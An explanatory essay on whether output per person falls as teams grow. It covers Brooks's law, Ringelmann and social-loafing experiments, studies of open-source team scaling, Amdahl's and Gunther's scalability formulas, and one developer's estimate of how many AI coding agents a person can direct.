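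Maxim Khailo, a developer who blogs as mempko, tried to calculate where that point lies in *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* (September 2026). When Khailo wrote code by hand, in 2019–2021, the monthly total was about 14,700 net new lines. With four agents at once, each on a separate code repository, it was about 70,400. Khailo estimates that eight agents would produce slightly less, about 67,000. That figure is a projection from a formula that the computer scientist Neil Gunther devised for machines with many processors:

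speedup = *N* / (1 + σ(*N* − 1) + κ*N*(*N* − 1))

Here *N* is the number of agents, and the speedup is relative to a single agent. σ (sigma) represents time spent waiting for a shared resource, in this case Khailo's planning and reviewing. κ (kappa) represents overhead that grows with the number of pairs of agents, and Khailo uses it for the effort of switching between them. With σ at 0.12 and κ at 0.032, the speedup is 2.29 with four agents, peaks at about five, and falls to 2.20 with eight.

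Khailo calculated σ from records of past work but does not explain how he arrived at κ, which strongly affects the result. If κ were half as large, eight agents would produce about 13% more than four. It is also unclear why switching between agents on unrelated projects should take time in proportion to the number of pairs. The evidence is one developer's experience, measured in lines of code, which are a poor indicator of how useful the code is. It shows that one person can work productively with four agents, but not whether eight would be too many.

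Garicano's reasoning suggests that the limit depends on how often agents need help and how long each request takes. If an agent needs five minutes of a person's attention every hour, one person can direct twelve. If it needs five minutes once in an eight-hour day, one person can direct 96. According to Khailo, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang expects a similar ratio of 100 agents per employee. But an agent that works alone all day also produces more to check. If reviewing its day's work takes 40 minutes, one person can again direct only twelve.

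People can get around this limit by putting an agent in charge of other agents, and in one project a single agent led 999 others. The person then has fewer reports to read, but instructions pass through an extra layer before reaching the agents that do the work.

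## Why can adding people to a late software project delay it further?

People added to a late software project join work that others have already planned and partly done. Fred Brooks warned that "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later," a claim known as Brooks's law. He based it on his time at IBM, where he managed OS/360, the operating system for the company's System/360 computers, in 1964 and 1965. At the peak, over 1,000 people worked on OS/360, including writers, clerks and machine operators. The project took about 5,000 person-years of work between 1963 and 1966. OS/360 was still late, used more memory than planned and cost several times the estimate.

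In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks (1975) blamed part of the problem on the unit managers used for planning, the man-month, which is the work one person does in a month. Cost depends on the number of people times the number of months, so twelve people for one month cost as much as three people for four. Brooks argued that progress depends on that product only when people can split up a task and don't need to talk to each other, as when they pick cotton.

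### What newcomers cost

Adding people to a late project creates three kinds of extra work. First, the team has to divide the program again. If three programmers have each taken a third of it, a team of five needs five parts, so some finished work is wasted and there are more pieces to test together. Second, newcomers have to learn the technology, the project's aims and the plan. Only people who already know the project can teach them, and those people would otherwise be finishing it. Third, a larger team has more communicating to do. Going from three people to five raises the number of pairs from 3 to 10. Brooks (1995) recalled that every programmer on OS/360 had a copy of a project workbook that grew to over 10,000 pages.

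Redividing the work and training newcomers take time once, soon after the newcomers arrive, while the extra communication takes time for as long as the team stays large. *Brooks's Law*, an entry in an online dictionary of programmers' slang, mentions only the work of communicating, which grows faster than the team does. That explanation fits a very large team, but for a small team near its deadline, the time spent on redividing and training can matter more because little time is left to make it up.

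Some steps also have to wait for others, however many people are available. Nobody can test a whole system until all its parts exist. Brooks recommended giving a third of the schedule to planning, a sixth to coding, and a quarter each to testing the parts and the complete system. If extra programmers halved the coding time and changed nothing else, the schedule would shrink by only a twelfth. Extra people can't speed up a step that nobody can split, but they delay the project only when they find too little useful work to make up for the three kinds of extra work they create.

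### A late project, step by step

Brooks gives the example of a job estimated at 12 man-months, which three people are supposed to finish in four months. They have a milestone at the end of each month, but they take two months to reach the first one. Suppose the manager decides that only this first quarter was harder than expected. The rest still needs 9 man-months, and two months remain before the deadline. Finishing on time would take 4.5 people, so the manager adds two to the three already working.

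One of the three then spends a month training the two newcomers, which uses three man-months that nobody had planned for. The other two complete two man-months of the original work, leaving seven. The team now has five trained people and one month, enough for only five man-months of work, so it will miss the deadline even without the added time for redividing the work and extra testing. Brooks concludes that the product will be just as late as if nobody had joined.

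Training alone does not produce that result. Without newcomers, three people would need three more months for the remaining 9 man-months of work and would finish five months after the start. With newcomers, five people could do the last 7 man-months in 1.4 months and finish after 4.4 months. The larger team would take the full five months only if redividing the work, extra testing and communication took another 3 man-months, and longer only if they took more. Brooks does not estimate this extra work, so his example shows how adding people can fail to help, but his claim that it delays the project further rests on his experience.

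Adding people increases the total labor in either case. Three people working for five months use 15 man-months. The enlarged team uses 18 if it finishes after 4.4 months and 21 if it takes five.

The same reasoning gives a general rule for when newcomers pay back their training. Suppose *m* newcomers join, training them takes *t* months and occupies *k* experienced people full time, and redividing the work costs *R* man-months. When training ends, the team is *kt* + *R* man-months behind where it would have been without them. From then on it gains *m* man-months every month, so it catches up

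*t* + (*kt* + *R*)/*m*

months after the newcomers join. They bring delivery forward only if the original team would have needed longer than that to finish. The table gives the number of months for two newcomers and one trainer.

| Length of training | No cost of redividing | 1 man-month | 3 man-months |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Two weeks | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.25 |
| One month | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
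| Two months | 3 | 3.5 | 4.5 |

In Brooks's example, the original team needs three more months, so newcomers help wherever the table shows less than 3 and cause a delay wherever it shows more. The top row applies to workers who arrive fully trained, as copies of an AI model might. They still have to make up for the time lost redividing the work. The formula leaves out the extra communication, which lowers the monthly gain. If communication uses up the whole gain, or if the newcomers have to wait for earlier steps, the team never catches up.

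The manager might instead decide that every quarter of the job will take twice as long as planned. Then 18 man-months remain, and finishing in two months would take nine people, so the manager adds six. Brooks left this calculation to the reader but had no doubt that the original three would finish sooner and make a better product than the team of nine.

The arithmetic does not obviously support Brooks. The original three people would need six more months, or 18 man-months, to finish. Even if they stopped work for a month to train six newcomers, the team of nine could then finish in two months, for a total of three months instead of six. To cancel that gain, redividing the work and communicating would have to use up 27 man-months, more than the 18 that remained. The overhead could be large, since a team of nine has 36 pairs of people and a team of three has only 3, but Brooks would need evidence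 that it is that large. The further a project is from completion, the more time newcomers have to become useful.

### When the rule applies

Brooks introduced his law with the words "oversimplifying outrageously", and it covers only projects that are already late. An article in Communications of the ACM criticizes people for inferring the law from a much weaker observation. Everyone agrees that a manager cannot hire 36 developers to finish in a month what three would finish in a year, but it doesn't follow that adding two developers to a late project will delay it.

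The software engineer Steve McConnell used to repeat Brooks's law to younger managers but later stopped believing it. *Brooks' Law Repealed?* (McConnell, 1999) describes a typical project with a 12-month schedule. In month 11 the team admits it will be late, and the manager adds two people and promises delivery in month 14. The software comes out in month 16 without some of the planned features, and the developers blame the manager for adding people. But the new date was a guess, and nobody knows when the original team would have finished. McConnell cites a report that the average business software project overran its schedule by 120%. With estimates that poor, a project can miss its new date even if the newcomers helped.

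McConnell also thinks Brooks exaggerated how long training takes. He argues that three people who have worked for only two months can't have done enough to keep a newcomer studying for a month. In the table, cutting training from a month to two weeks means that the newcomers' work makes up for the lost time three quarters of a month sooner.

According to McConnell, a project that seems three weeks from completion is often six months away, which leaves plenty of time for newcomers to learn the work. This is a good reason to doubt developers who say it is too late to add anyone. But a manager who can't tell how much work is left also can't tell whether newcomers will save more time than their training takes. McConnell accepts that every project eventually reaches a point where more people do harm, and he expects managers of well-tracked projects to recognize it. He shows that the usual anecdotes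 are weak evidence for Brooks's law, but not that the law is wrong, because he has no records comparing late projects that added people with late projects that did not.

### Simulations of late projects

In their 1991 book *Software Project Dynamics*, Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick used a simulation to compare the same project with and without extra people, which no manager can do with a real project. Their model, which Brooks discusses in the anniversary edition of *The Mythical Man-Month*, was of a medium-sized project in which newcomers learn gradually and need training and communication. Adding people when the project was late always raised its cost but did not always delay it further. The newcomers slowed the team at first and took weeks to make up for it, so adding them early was much safer.

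In *Brooks' Law Revisited*, Hsia, Hsu and Kung (1999) simulated many arrangements of tasks to find out when adding people delays delivery. Extra people again raised the cost every time, but they delayed the project only when the tasks had to be done in a fixed order to a certain degree. This fits the payback formula, because the team spends time on training and redividing the work in any case, and it loses time overall if the newcomers have to wait for someone else's results.

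When people leave, their replacements also need training. In another simulation, Abdel-Hamid's *A Study of Staff Turnover, Acquisition, and Assimilation* found that the rates at which people leave, join and settle in can raise a project's cost and duration by as much as 40 to 60%.

Brooks points out that Abdel-Hamid and Madnick's simulation left out the work of redividing tasks, which he had often found considerable. This omission makes adding people look better than it is. Richard Stutzke's simpler model also left out that work, along with the extra communication, which he considered a minor effect. But Stutzke checked his model against a real project that had slipped midway, and its managers had doubled the staff and still met the original deadline. This one success shows that Brooks's law has exceptions, though not how common they are. Brooks continued to defend his law as the best "zeroth-order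 approximation to the truth", a crude first guess that should stop managers from adding people automatically.

### Evidence from project records

Records of real projects tell us more about large teams than about people who join late. Brooks cites Barry Boehm's study of 63 software projects, most of them in aerospace. Boehm found that the cheapest schedule, in months, was about

2.5 × (man-months of work)^(1/3).

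A job of 1,000 man-months should therefore take 25 months, with 40 people on average. A job eight times as large should take twice as long, with four times as many people. Hardly any projects succeeded in less than three quarters of the time the formula gives, however many people worked on them. For Brooks's 12 man-months, the formula gives 5.7 months, and three quarters of that is 4.3. If the formula holds for such a small job, the four-month plan was unrealistic from the start, and the manager should have asked for a later date instead of more people.

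Quantitative Software Management (QSM), a company that sells tools for estimating software projects, used its database of completed projects to compare unusually large teams with more normally staffed teams on projects of similar size. Kate Armel and Donald Beckett of QSM report the results in Project Times' *Adding Manpower to a Late Software Project Makes it Later*. On projects of up to 100,000 lines of code, the large teams finished in about average time or faster. On bigger projects, they lost that advantage and at best kept the schedule within the normal range.

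In a summary of the analysis, QSM's *An Empirical Examination of Brooks' Law* calls the effect of adding staff on lateness "hard to tell", but the harm to cost and quality was clearer. Heavily staffed projects cost about three times the average at 50,000 lines of code and almost eight times the average at a million. They also had more defects for their size, and the gap widened as projects grew. This pattern fits Brooks's view that much debugging is repairing the results of miscommunication.

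These comparisons do not test Brooks's law directly, because Armel and Beckett measured average team size, not whether people joined after a project fell behind. Managers may also assign more people to projects that are difficult or already in trouble, which would make large teams look worse than they are. Brooks had the same problem with figures for four programs of similar size. Programmers produced about 600 words of code per man-year on control programs, which run a computer, and about 2,200 on translators, which convert programs into a form the machine can run. The control programs had larger teams, but they were also more complex. In an article version of *The Mythical Man-Month*, he says he can't tell whether the complexity required more people or having more people created extra work.

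### The surgical team

Brooks wanted fewer people to design each program. He cited a study of experienced programmers in which the best were about ten times as productive as the worst, and he agreed with managers who preferred a small team of excellent people. But such a team would be too slow for a system as large as OS/360. Brooks imagined ten programmers who were seven times as productive as mediocre ones, and whose productivity was multiplied by seven again because they needed less communication. To do 5,000 person-years of work, they would still need 5,000/(10 × 7 × 7), or about ten years.

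He therefore took up a proposal by Harlan Mills to organize programmers like a surgical team. One chief programmer, the surgeon, designs the program, writes it, tests it and documents it. A copilot knows all the code and discusses the design but is not responsible for any of it. The other eight people support the surgeon:

- an administrator and an editor, each with a secretary
- a clerk who keeps the team's records
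- a toolsmith who maintains its software tools
- a tester
- an expert in the programming language.

When two programmers share a job as equals, each designs a part, and they have to negotiate over things like who gets how much of the computer's memory. In a surgical team, the surgeon makes those decisions. If the other nine members dealt only with the surgeon, the team would have 9 communication links, instead of the 45 it would have if everyone dealt with everyone else. Adding support staff also doesn't require splitting up the design.

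For a project with 200 people, Brooks suggested twenty of these teams. Only the twenty surgeons would then have to coordinate their designs, which reduces the number of pairs from 19,900 to 190. They would follow an overall plan from a single system architect. When Brooks wrote, the team structure had produced excellent results in one small trial. A project of this size would need twenty very talented programmers with about ten years' experience each.

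Brooks had once given design work to a large group instead of a few people, and regretted it. On OS/360, the manager of architecture had ten good people and wanted ten months to write the specifications, three months more than the schedule allowed. Another manager had 150 people who would supposedly sit idle in the meantime, and promised they would write the specifications on schedule. Brooks gave them the job, and they finished three months late. Their design was also inconsistent, which he estimated added a year to debugging.

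## Does output per person fall as human groups grow?

It is hard to tell from records of software projects how team size affects output, because managers often choose the size according to how hard the job is. Psychologists avoid this problem by assigning people to work alone or in groups. The oldest such measurements come from Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who tested in the 1880s how well people could push or pull a load. *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) reports that he had only a secondary interest in comparing groups with individuals, but psychologists now use the term "Ringelmann effect" for the fall in output per person as a group grows.

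People pulling alone averaged 63 kg of force. Three people together pulled 160 kg, or 85% of three times the solo average, and eight pulled 248 kg, or 49%. Total output still grew, with a scaling exponent λ of about 0.66 between one person and eight.

The psychologist Ivan Steiner used the term "process loss" for the gap between what a group's members could produce together and what they do produce. *The case of process loss in a variety of tasks* gives his formula as actual productivity equals potential productivity minus process loss. Steiner noticed that the losses Ringelmann measured grew in proportion to the number of pairs of members in the group.

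| People | Sum of solo pulls | Actual pull | Process loss | Pairs | Loss per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 126 kg | 117 kg | 9 kg | 1 | 9 kg |
| 3 | 189 kg | 160 kg | 29 kg | 3 | 10 kg |
| 8 | 504 kg | 248 kg | 256 kg | 28 | 9 kg |

A loss of 9 kg per pair could come from poor coordination, since any two people may pull at different moments or in different directions. But it is the same as each person pulling about 4.5 kg less for each person added, so people trying less hard in larger groups could produce exactly the same figures. The rule also can't hold for much larger groups, because it implies that fifteen people would pull with no force at all.

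### Separating effort from coordination

Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, first repeated the pulling test with 17 groups of six male students. Footrests and a taut rope kept them from slipping or pulling at an angle. Pairs pulled at 91% of their solo strength, groups of three at 82% and groups of six at 78%. The differences between groups of three and larger groups were not statistically reliable, so most of the loss came with the second and third members.

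They then tested 36 other students in sham groups. Each student stood blindfolded at the front of the rope while up to five assistants behind them swayed it slightly and made sounds of exertion, but did not pull. Because the student had nobody to coordinate with, any drop in force had to come from reduced effort. Students pulled at 85% of their solo strength when they thought they were in a group of three, and at 86% when they thought they were in a group of six. Real groups of six had lost 22 percentage points, so reduced effort could account for about 14 of them. This split is rough because different students took part in each study.

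The test was also flawed because whoever wasn't pulling stood and watched, so a student pulling alone had an audience of five, and people may try harder when watched. In *Many Hands Make Light the Work*, Latané, Williams and Harkins (1979) kept the audience constant. They asked groups of six male students to shout as loudly as possible while wearing blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of a crowd shouting. On some trials, one student heard through his headphones that others would shout too, while the others heard that only he should shout.

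| Group size | Sound pressure per person, real groups | Sound pressure per person, sham groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 66% | 82% |
| 6 | 36% | 74% |

Latané and his colleagues called the drop in effort social loafing. They attributed about half of the total loss to loafing and the rest to poor coordination, which they took to include sound waves partly canceling each other.

Physics may explain all of that second half. When people shout independently, the power of their sounds adds up but the pressure does not. *N* equally loud people produce only √*N* times the pressure of one, so six people making a full effort would each register at 41% of their solo level. In an earlier experiment, Latané's team had students clap and cheer in view of each other, and measured 71%, 51% and 40% per person in groups of two, four and six. The square-root rule alone predicts 71%, 50% and 41%,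 so that experiment is no evidence that anyone loafed or coordinated badly. The sham groups are better evidence of loafing, because only one person was making noise.

In the sham groups, each person's effort fell roughly as group size to the power −0.14. If reduced effort were the only loss, λ would be 0.86. Latané and his colleagues suggested that people hold back because nobody can tell who contributed what, so each person gets only a share of the credit for extra effort. If so, a group could reduce loafing by measuring each member's work, even if coordination were no easier. They also pointed out that collective work need not reduce output. In 1963, cows on Israel's collective farms gave 21% more milk than those in the country's other herds.

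These experiments show that people often try less hard in groups, but they are weak evidence about coordination overhead in office work, because someone pulling a rope has no plan to learn and no messages to read. The students also couldn't gain anything by specializing, since they all did the same thing at the same time.

### Do open-source teams get more or less productive?

Open-source software projects publish a record of every change, so researchers can study teams of over a thousand people. Two groups at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, analyzed such records and reached opposite conclusions.

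*How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?* (Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi, 2014) found that output grew faster than team size in software projects. It compared the number of developers active in a five-day period with the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, they made. Across 164 projects, commits grew on average as the number of active developers raised to a power of about 4/3, so twice as many developers made about 2.5 times as many commits. The advantage shrank as teams grew and was gone by about 30 to 50 active developers.

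Ingo Scholtes and colleagues (2016) found the reverse in 58 popular projects with more than 50 developers each. They counted anyone who had contributed in the previous 295 days as a team member, and measured output mainly by the number of characters of code changed per week. Teams twice as large changed about 22% fewer characters per active developer. In the projects where productivity fell most steeply, the number of colleagues whose code each developer had to build on also tended to grow faster. *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019) cites this as a sign that coordination overhead is one cause of the decline.

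In their reply, *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2019), Maillart and Sornette argued that the results conflict less than they seem to, because Scholtes's team had left out the small projects where the advantage is greatest. They also objected to using averages, because a few people do most of the work in open source. A larger group is more likely to include one of those people. Suppose one developer in a hundred makes 1,000 commits and everyone else makes one. A group of 10 will usually make 10 commits, while a group of 100 will typically make about 1,100. Ten times the people then produce 110 times the output, although nobody has become more productive by working with others. Sornette's team proposed this as one of two possible explanations for their result, but did not try to distinguish it from the other, which is that one developer's commits prompt colleagues to make more.

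In *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Gut and Goldman (2024) applied each team's method to the other's projects to test whether the choice of projects explained the disagreement. The table gives the number of projects in which output grew faster than team size.

| Projects chosen by | Sornette's method | Scholtes's method |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's team | 147 of 148 | 29 of 159 |
| Scholtes's team | 55 of 58 | 0 of 58 |

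The method clearly mattered more than the projects. Gut and Goldman found a bias in each team's method. Sornette's team calculated a slope for each 250-day stretch of a project and kept only the statistically significant ones, which tended to remove slopes near zero and raise the average. Scholtes's team included the first days of each project, when one or two people often upload code they wrote earlier, which makes small teams look extremely productive.

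Correcting for these biases narrowed the gap between the two methods' results but did not close it. When Gut and Goldman kept all the slopes, Sornette's method still showed output growing faster than team size in 85% of all projects. When they left out the first 330 days, Scholtes's method showed this in 37%.

Different ways of counting people probably explain some of the remaining difference between the two exponents, and neither exponent isolates the effect of coordination on output. In the week before a release, more developers may be active and each may be busier, so Sornette's five-day counts can produce a high exponent even if developers do not help each other. Scholtes's 295-day window includes someone who corrected one typo nine months ago as a full member, which lowers output per person in any project that attracts casual helpers.

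### A larger sample

On GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, small projects vastly outnumber large ones. In *Big Data = Big Insights?* (2022), Gote, Mavrodiev, Scholtes and a colleague found 95,763 suitable projects with two to four developers but only 28 with 872 or more. A random sample would have included hardly any large teams, so they drew projects from ten size bands. Their final sample had 201 projects, with teams of 2 to 1,711 people and more than 100,000 developers in total.

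They measured output in eight ways, from the number of commits to the complexity of the code people changed. On all eight measures, output per person was 13 to 21% lower in teams twice as large, which corresponds to a λ between about 0.66 and 0.80. The output measure therefore seems to matter much less than which projects researchers choose and how they count people.

Team size alone explained less than 15% of the variation in output per person. The most productive small teams produced about ten thousand times as much per person as the least productive. The statistical model explained about half of the variation once it also included how many colleagues' code each developer edited and what share of edits were to other people's code. Gote and colleagues found that, among teams alike in these two respects, teams twice as large had 22 to 30% lower output per person.

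This larger figure is harder to interpret because it describes teams that double in size while each member still edits the code of the same number of colleagues. In real teams of up to about 50 people, that number tends to grow with the team. Developers who edit more colleagues' code also produce more, perhaps because people who make more edits touch more colleagues' work. Gote and colleagues suggest that this link misled earlier researchers. It can make output per person seem to rise with team size in a sample dominated by small teams.

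Hoess, Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Oops!...I did it again*, repeated the analysis on ten of these projects, using four programs to extract the data. Output per person fell with team size in every case, but the estimated size of the fall was much less consistent. When output is measured by the number of functions (named blocks of code) changed, the original data for the ten projects imply a λ of about 0.48, while the new data imply 0.05 to 0.10. Most of this difference probably comes from a missing part of the original analysis that Hoess and colleagues had to rebuild, since even the program Gote's team had used now gave a λ of 0.08. The evidence that output per person falls as teams grow is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any particular exponent.

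All of these projects are open source, and Gote and colleagues caution that the pattern may not hold for commercial software. Output per person could fall faster there, because employees who must deliver a complete product by a deadline may need more coordination than volunteers who choose their own tasks.

### What would happen if one more person joined?

A manager can't use a correlation across projects, even a reliable one, to predict what would happen if one more person joined. Suppose a project has five regular developers who each make 100 changes a month. It becomes popular, and 15 occasional helpers join who each make five changes a month. The project now has 20 people making 575 changes, so output per person has fallen from 100 to about 29, and λ between those two sizes is only 0.1. Yet the original developers still make 100 changes each, and the project gains 75 changes a month.

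Large projects differ from small ones in more than headcount. They are often older, and their users may depend on them not to break, so each change may need more testing. The same developers might work just as slowly on such a project in a team of five. Following one project over time, as the two Zurich teams did, removes some of these differences, but the project also changes as it grows.

The opposite error is also possible. If productive projects attract more contributors, larger teams may look more productive than they would if team size were assigned at random. To measure the effect of adding people, researchers have to set group size themselves, as Ingham and Latané did, but with a task that requires thought.

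### Experiments on harder problems

For *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016) recruited 47 online teams of one to 32 people to do a task called crisis mapping. Participants read messages posted during a disaster, decided which ones described real damage, and marked the events on a shared map. Volunteers do the same work in actual emergencies, and the experimental teams did about as well as a group of those volunteers.

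People in teams put in less effort than people working independently, partly because they chose easier and less productive parts of the job. But they collaborated more as teams grew. In the largest teams, the added collaboration outweighed the reduced effort, and these teams outperformed the same number of people working independently. Only a few of the 47 teams were that large.

This comparison is easier for a team to win than Ringelmann's was. If 32 people separately map the same disaster, many will report the same events, so their combined map is worth much less than 32 times one person's. A team can beat that combined map by avoiding duplication and still produce less per person than someone working alone. The experiment therefore shows that communication can be worth the time it takes, but it does not show that λ is above 1.

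In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) varied task difficulty instead. Participants had to assign students to dormitory rooms, satisfying as many preferences as possible without breaking any rules. More students, rooms and rules made the problem harder. They first tested 1,200 people individually, then randomly assigned them to work alone or in groups of three on similar problems.

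The researchers compared each group with the best of three people who worked independently. On complex problems, groups were as fast as the fastest individual and earned more points per minute than the most efficient one. They did not have this advantage on simple problems, because the time they spent interacting outweighed the gains. Groups also found better solutions than all but the highest-scoring individuals.

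A group of three uses three minutes of labor every minute, so to match one person's points per person-minute, it has to earn points three times as fast. It can earn more points per minute than the most efficient individual without reaching that rate. Groups are therefore a good choice when a difficult problem is urgent or when nobody knows in advance who is best at it. If the aim is to solve as many separate problems as possible, three people working alone may do better.

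Both experiments suggest that the benefits of working together grow with task complexity, and can grow faster than the costs. But the participants were strangers working together briefly, so the results do not cover the training and long-term communication that make up much of the overhead in a company.

### Team size in science

In science, the kind of output may change with team size. Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, analyzed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They wanted to know whether later work replaced or built on what came before, and measured this with a disruption index:

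*D* = (*n*₁ − *n*₂) / (*n*₁ + *n*₂ + *n*₃)

For a given paper, *n*₁ is the number of later papers that cite it but none of its references, *n*₂ is the number that cite both, and *n*₃ is the number that cite only its references. *D* is close to 1 if later papers cite the paper without its references, and close to −1 if they always cite them together.

Papers by larger teams had lower disruption scores, which Wu and colleagues took to mean that small teams open up new directions and large teams develop existing ones. Differences in topic explained only a small part of the pattern, and most of it remained when they compared papers by the same scientist working in smaller and larger teams. This makes it less likely that the pattern arises because small teams attract more original people, though scientists may still choose small teams for their more unusual ideas.

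Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025) object to the index in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*. When a paper has a long reference list, later authors are more likely to cite one of its sources, which lowers *D* however original the paper is. They reanalyzed the relation between *D* and team size and found that it was very small and turned positive above about eight authors. The claim that large teams are less original is therefore much weaker than the size of the dataset suggests. The index also does not measure output per person, because it does not count how many papers a scientist produces.

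The table lists the main findings on group size.

| Study | Task | Group sizes | Direction of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ringelmann (1880s) | Pulling a load | 1 to 8 | Output per person falls, to 49% at eight |
| Ingham and colleagues | Pulling a rope | 1 to 6 | Output per person falls, then levels off near 80% |
| Latané and colleagues | Shouting in sham groups | 1 to 6 | Effort per person falls, to 74% at six |
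| Sornette and colleagues | Open-source software | 5 to 1,678 contributors | Output per person rises; no gain above 30 to 50 active developers |
| Scholtes and colleagues | Open-source software | More than 50 | Output per person falls |
| Gote and colleagues | Open-source software | 2 to 1,711 | Output per person is 13 to 21% lower when size doubles |
| Mao and colleagues | Crisis mapping | 1 to 32 | Effort per person falls, but the largest teams beat the same number of separate workers |
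| Almaatouq and colleagues | Assigning rooms | 1 and 3 | Groups beat the most efficient individual on complex problems only |
| Wu and colleagues | Papers, patents and software | 1 upward | Larger teams score lower on disruption; output per person not measured |

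## Is coordination the real limit, and can it be lowered?

Output per person fell in most of the groups that researchers measured, but that alone doesn't show that people lost the time to coordination. At least five other causes can make returns sublinear even if nobody in the group ever sends a message. (The figures in the next four paragraphs are invented.)

People may work less hard in a group because they keep less of what they earn. Suppose ten people share their income equally, so each keeps a tenth of what an extra hour brings in. If the strain of another hour rises in proportion to the hours already worked, each will stop after a tenth of the hours that someone working alone would put in. The group then produces as much as one person working alone, so λ is 0. Employers avoid this extreme by checking on people and paying them for their own work.

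A firm that hires the best applicants first gets less from each later one. If the first ten people produce 10 units a week each, the next ten produce 9 each, and so on down to 6, then fifty people produce 400 units a week, four times the output of the first ten.

People who don't know what their colleagues are doing may also do the same work twice. Suppose a program has 100 bugs and each tester finds a random 20 of them. Two testers find 36 different bugs on average, and ten find about 89, only 4.5 times as many as one tester finds. More communication would reduce this duplication.

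Problems can also get harder as a group uses up the easy gains. If the first improvement to a product takes one day to find, the second takes two, and so on, then ten improvements take 55 days of work and twenty take 210. Doubling the number of improvements takes nearly four times the work, even for one person working alone.

Finally, some steps have to wait for others. Computer designers have worked out most precisely how much this can cost.

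### Two formulas from computing

Amdahl (1967) doubted that computers with many processors would be much faster than computers with one. About 40% of the instructions computers carried out were housekeeping, such as managing data, which seemed to have to run in sequence. Even a special-purpose machine probably could not cut that share by two-thirds. Amdahl concluded that housekeeping alone would limit the speedup to a factor of five to seven.

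His paper contained no equations, but engineers now write the argument as Amdahl's law. If a fraction σ of a job is serial, *N* workers do it

*N* / (1 + σ(*N* − 1))

times as fast as one. As *N* grows, this approaches 1/σ. A job that takes one person 100 hours, 5 of them serial, will take at least 5 hours however many people join, so it can never go more than 20 times faster.

Neil Gunther's universal scalability law, which Khailo applied to AI agents, adds a cost for every pair of workers:

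*N* / (1 + σ(*N* − 1) + κ*N*(*N* − 1))

In *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, Gunther (2008) shows that total output peaks at √((1 − σ)/κ) workers and then falls. With σ at 0.02 and κ at 0.0005, the peak is near 44 workers, who together produce about 16 times as much as one.

| Workers | Amdahl's law, 5% serial | Universal scalability law, σ = 0.02, κ = 0.0005 |
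|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| 44 | 14.0 | 15.7 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 12.6 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 1.9 |

Both formulas describe computers and apply to people only by analogy. Gunther compares the overhead per pair to Brooks's law, but he was describing the work of keeping copies of data consistent. Unlike processors, people can also decide to stop talking to most of their colleagues.

Gunther derives the formulas from a factory where machines break down and wait for a single repairer. If a machine runs for 95 minutes and a repair takes 5, σ is 5/100, or 0.05. The same arithmetic applies to a team whose members each need 5 minutes of their manager's time after 95 minutes of work. Amdahl's law gives the worst case, in which everyone needs the manager at the same moment and twenty people do the work of about ten. They would do the work of twenty if their questions never overlapped. So σ depends partly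 on scheduling, and some of what the formula treats as serial work is time spent waiting for a coordinator.

### Telling the causes apart

Each cause should leave different traces.

| Cause | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Coordination overhead | Messages and meetings take a larger share of each person's time in larger groups |
| Serial steps | People sit idle until others finish, and the loss disappears when they work on separate jobs |
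| Conflicting incentives | Output recovers when each person's pay depends on their own results |
| Weaker recruits | The loss disappears when researchers assign people to groups at random |
| Duplicated effort | The same results turn up more than once |
| Harder problems | One person working for ten months shows the same loss as ten people working for one |

Measuring only small groups won't settle whether coordination is the real limit. In the table of speedups, ten workers with coordination overhead for every pair produce 8.2 times as much as one, and so do ten workers with no such overhead on a job that is 2.5% serial. The difference becomes obvious only in larger groups. At 100 workers, the predicted speedup is 12.6 with the pairwise overhead and 29 without it. Even for machines, hardly anyone except Gunther has analyzed what happens beyond the peak, according to *Scalability in Computing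 and Robotics* (2020).

The rope-pulling and shouting experiments come closest to a proper test, because they rule out weaker recruits as a cause and isolate lost effort. The causes are much harder to separate in the records of open-source projects, since larger projects also tend to be older and attract more casual helpers.

Coordination clearly takes up many hours of office workers' time through email and meetings, but the evidence doesn't show that it is the main reason for sublinear returns. Clockwise's calendar data suggest that meeting time per person rises only slightly with the size of the organization. Time logs could understate the problem, though, because a firm can cut meetings and accept more duplicated work instead, which the logs wouldn't count as coordination.

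### What limits specialization

Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limits how finely people divide their work, because a village can't keep a specialist busy. Becker and Murphy argue in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1994, first published in 1992) that the cost of coordinating specialists is usually the tighter limit.

Cities have many pediatricians with much the same training. If market size were what limited specialization, two people in the same city would rarely offer the same skill, because they could gain by dividing it between them. Each pediatrician could learn more by treating only one disease, but parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several doctors. Pediatricians do specialize in conditions that take a lot of knowledge to treat, such as cancer and liver disease. Becker and Murphy ask the same question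 about Smith's pin factory, where each worker did one step of making a pin. England had several such factories, and they ask why these didn't merge and divide the steps further.

In their model, a larger team lets each member concentrate on fewer tasks, which raises output per person, but it also raises the cost of coordination per person. As an invented example, suppose each member of a team of *n* produces 10√*n* units, and coordination costs *cn* units per member. What remains for each person is

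10√*n* − *cn*,

which is highest when *n* = 25/*c*². If *c* is 1, the best team has 25 members, who each produce 50 units and lose 25 to coordination. If *c* falls to 0.5, the best team has 100 members, who each produce 100 units and lose 50. Halving the cost of coordination doubles what each person has left, but the team still spends half its output on coordinating, because it now pays to have more specialists. An organization that spends a lot of time on coordination is therefore not necessarily badly run, and better tools may not reduce the number of meetings.

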